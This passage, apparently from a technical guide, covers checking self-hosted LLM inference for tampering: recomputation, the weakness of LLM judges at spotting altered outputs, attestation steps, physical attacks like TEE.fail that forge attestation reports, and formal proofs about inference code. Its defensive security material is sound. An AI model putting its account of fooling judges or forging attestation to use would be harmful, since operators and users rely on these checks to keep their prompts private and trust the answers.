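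Having another language model judge whether answers look suspicious is a poor replacement, though it would be easier. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) tested this on deployments that the researchers tampered with in six ways. GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1% of the altered outputs, while simple text rules accepted 88.6%. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering, it flagged 54.0% of the clean outputs and 52.6% of the outputs produced with a tampered prompt. An altered answer can still be good text, and a judge given only the text has nothing to compare it with.

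### Setting up the check

The administrator has to choose between a copy of the same vLLM version and a different engine as the checker. The copy, running one request at a time on an otherwise idle machine, gives the smallest rounding differences. It would reveal interference between users, because it has no other users, but it would repeat any mistake vLLM makes with every request. A different engine can catch such mistakes if it doesn't share the faulty code, but it needs a wider threshold. With one model, Karvonen and colleagues found that the normal difference between vLLM and the transformers library was about as large as the effect of an 8-bit cache.

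For this firm, the copy of vLLM is better for daily checks because mixing up users is the more serious risk. A different engine can recheck a few hundred answers after each update. If 3,000 prompts and answers average 2,000 tokens each, a checker that reads 5,000 tokens per second needs 20 minutes to read them all. The checker should run on a separate machine so that someone who has taken over the server can't falsify the results.

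To recompute answers, the firm has to keep some real prompts for a while, which conflicts with the advice not to log them. The chat program can limit the harm by sending only the sampled prompts to the checker, and the checker deletes each one after checking it. The personnel department's prompts need their own checker or should stay out of the sample.

An intruder who only copies prompts does not change the answers, so the server would still pass all 3,000 checks. Recomputation also does not detect when another user guesses prompts from cache timing.

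A customer of a closed model can't use these methods, because the provider keeps the weights secret. In principle, the provider could attach a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a secret model produced the answer. Such proofs still take far too much computation for daily use. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the most efficient earlier system takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as vLLM takes to read the same text. That system also proves the result for a whole-number version of the model, which may choose different tokens from the real one. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adds that a proof about a replay on such a version isn't evidence that the provider's normal engine ever ran the request.

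### What attestation proves

Attestation usually comes as part of confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. Someone who controls the host then can't simply read the prompts. A client establishes what it is talking to in four steps:

1. Measurement. While the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads.
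2. Signature. The processor signs this hash with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. A GPU in the same system signs a report on its own firmware and settings.
3. Check. The client verifies the signatures and compares the hash with a list of builds it accepts. It also sends a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
4. Key release. If everything matches, the client releases the key to the encrypted weights, or encrypts its prompt so that only this virtual machine can read it.

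*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system of this kind with Intel processors. The system also encrypts the connections among the GPUs and between them and the processor, because prompts and cached results travel over them. The slowdown is small, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which reports less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

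Apple uses similar steps in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone. Apple publishes the hash of every production build for these servers, which use its own chips, in a public log that it can extend but can't secretly rewrite. The phone encrypts a request only for servers whose build is in the log. Researchers can download the builds and inspect them. Apple also designed the servers without remote login and promises that they delete a request's data after answering it.

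Attestation isn't enough by itself, because a hash is useful only to someone who knows what software it belongs to. The log addresses this problem. The firm could keep its own small list of hashes for the vLLM images that have passed the overnight tests. It would also have to make sure the measured software checks everything it loads later. Otherwise the report covers the image the server started from but not the weights, the plugins or a publisher's Python code.

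### Attacks on attested hardware

A client that relies on attestation has to trust the chip makers. *PAL\*M* (2026), which builds on Intel processors and Nvidia's H100, assumes that both work as their makers describe, and it excludes attacks that only stop the service. According to the survey, manufacturers accepted weak protection against physical attacks in exchange for speed.

In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's memory module and its main board, built from parts costing less than $1,000. The memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled bytes, and the team used these patterns to recover secret signing keys from Intel's system. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for a machine that has no protection. The team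 also used the attack to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs. Battering RAM, another attack published that autumn, targets servers with older memory and uses a device costing about $50.

Both attacks require someone to open the server, so a technician at a cloud provider might carry them out but a stranger on the internet can't. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from their products' protections. Attestation is therefore most useful to a firm that rents its GPUs and wants to keep its prompts from the provider's software and remote staff. The hypothetical firm owns its server, so the people with physical access are mainly those who already run it.

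A vulnerable engine can also produce a valid report. A server running vLLM 0.14.0 could pass every step above and still be open to the attack through a malicious video. Clients can refuse such a server if someone removes the old build's hash from the accepted list as soon as a fix is released.

A provider with secret weights can combine attestation with recomputation. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the customer reruns parts of the computation inside attested hardware and compares the results with the provider's records, allowing for rounding. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider saves about 1 KB per token and commits to those records before it knows which answers a customer will audit. At 8,000 answers a day of 500 tokens each, the records take up about 4 GB a day. Both methods require the provider's cooperation, so a customer would have to ask for them in the contract.

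### Proofs about inference code

Attestation would be more useful if somebody had proved that the attested engine lacked certain faults. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof about the code that covers every possible input instead of a sample. Qin and colleagues proved that, in Vosti, each cached result equals what the model would have computed from the same text without a cache, and that no request can overwrite another's cached data. This rules out some of the mix-ups that GRIEF searches for, as long as the compiler, the GPU and a few connecting parts that they didn't verify also work. The proof doesn't establish that the answers are right, since, as they point out, an engine that always returned zeros would also be deterministic.

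Other researchers verify individual GPU routines, many of which language models now write. *ProofWright* (2025) automatically proves that such routines are free of memory errors and of conflicts between parallel threads, in about three minutes each. *LARK* (2026) verified nine of ten routines adapted from real projects. The tenth, from llm.c, a small program for training language models, had a real conflict between threads. Ordinary tests couldn't have caught it, because the program discards the affected value. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) found faults in routines that had passed both ordinary tests and proofs that treated rounded numbers as exact.

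None of these projects covers all of vLLM or llama.cpp. Vosti's engine has about 14,000 lines of code and needed 65,000 lines of proof. At the same ratio, vLLM's roughly 530,000 lines would need about 2.5 million lines of proof, and somebody would have to revise the proof whenever the code it covers changed.
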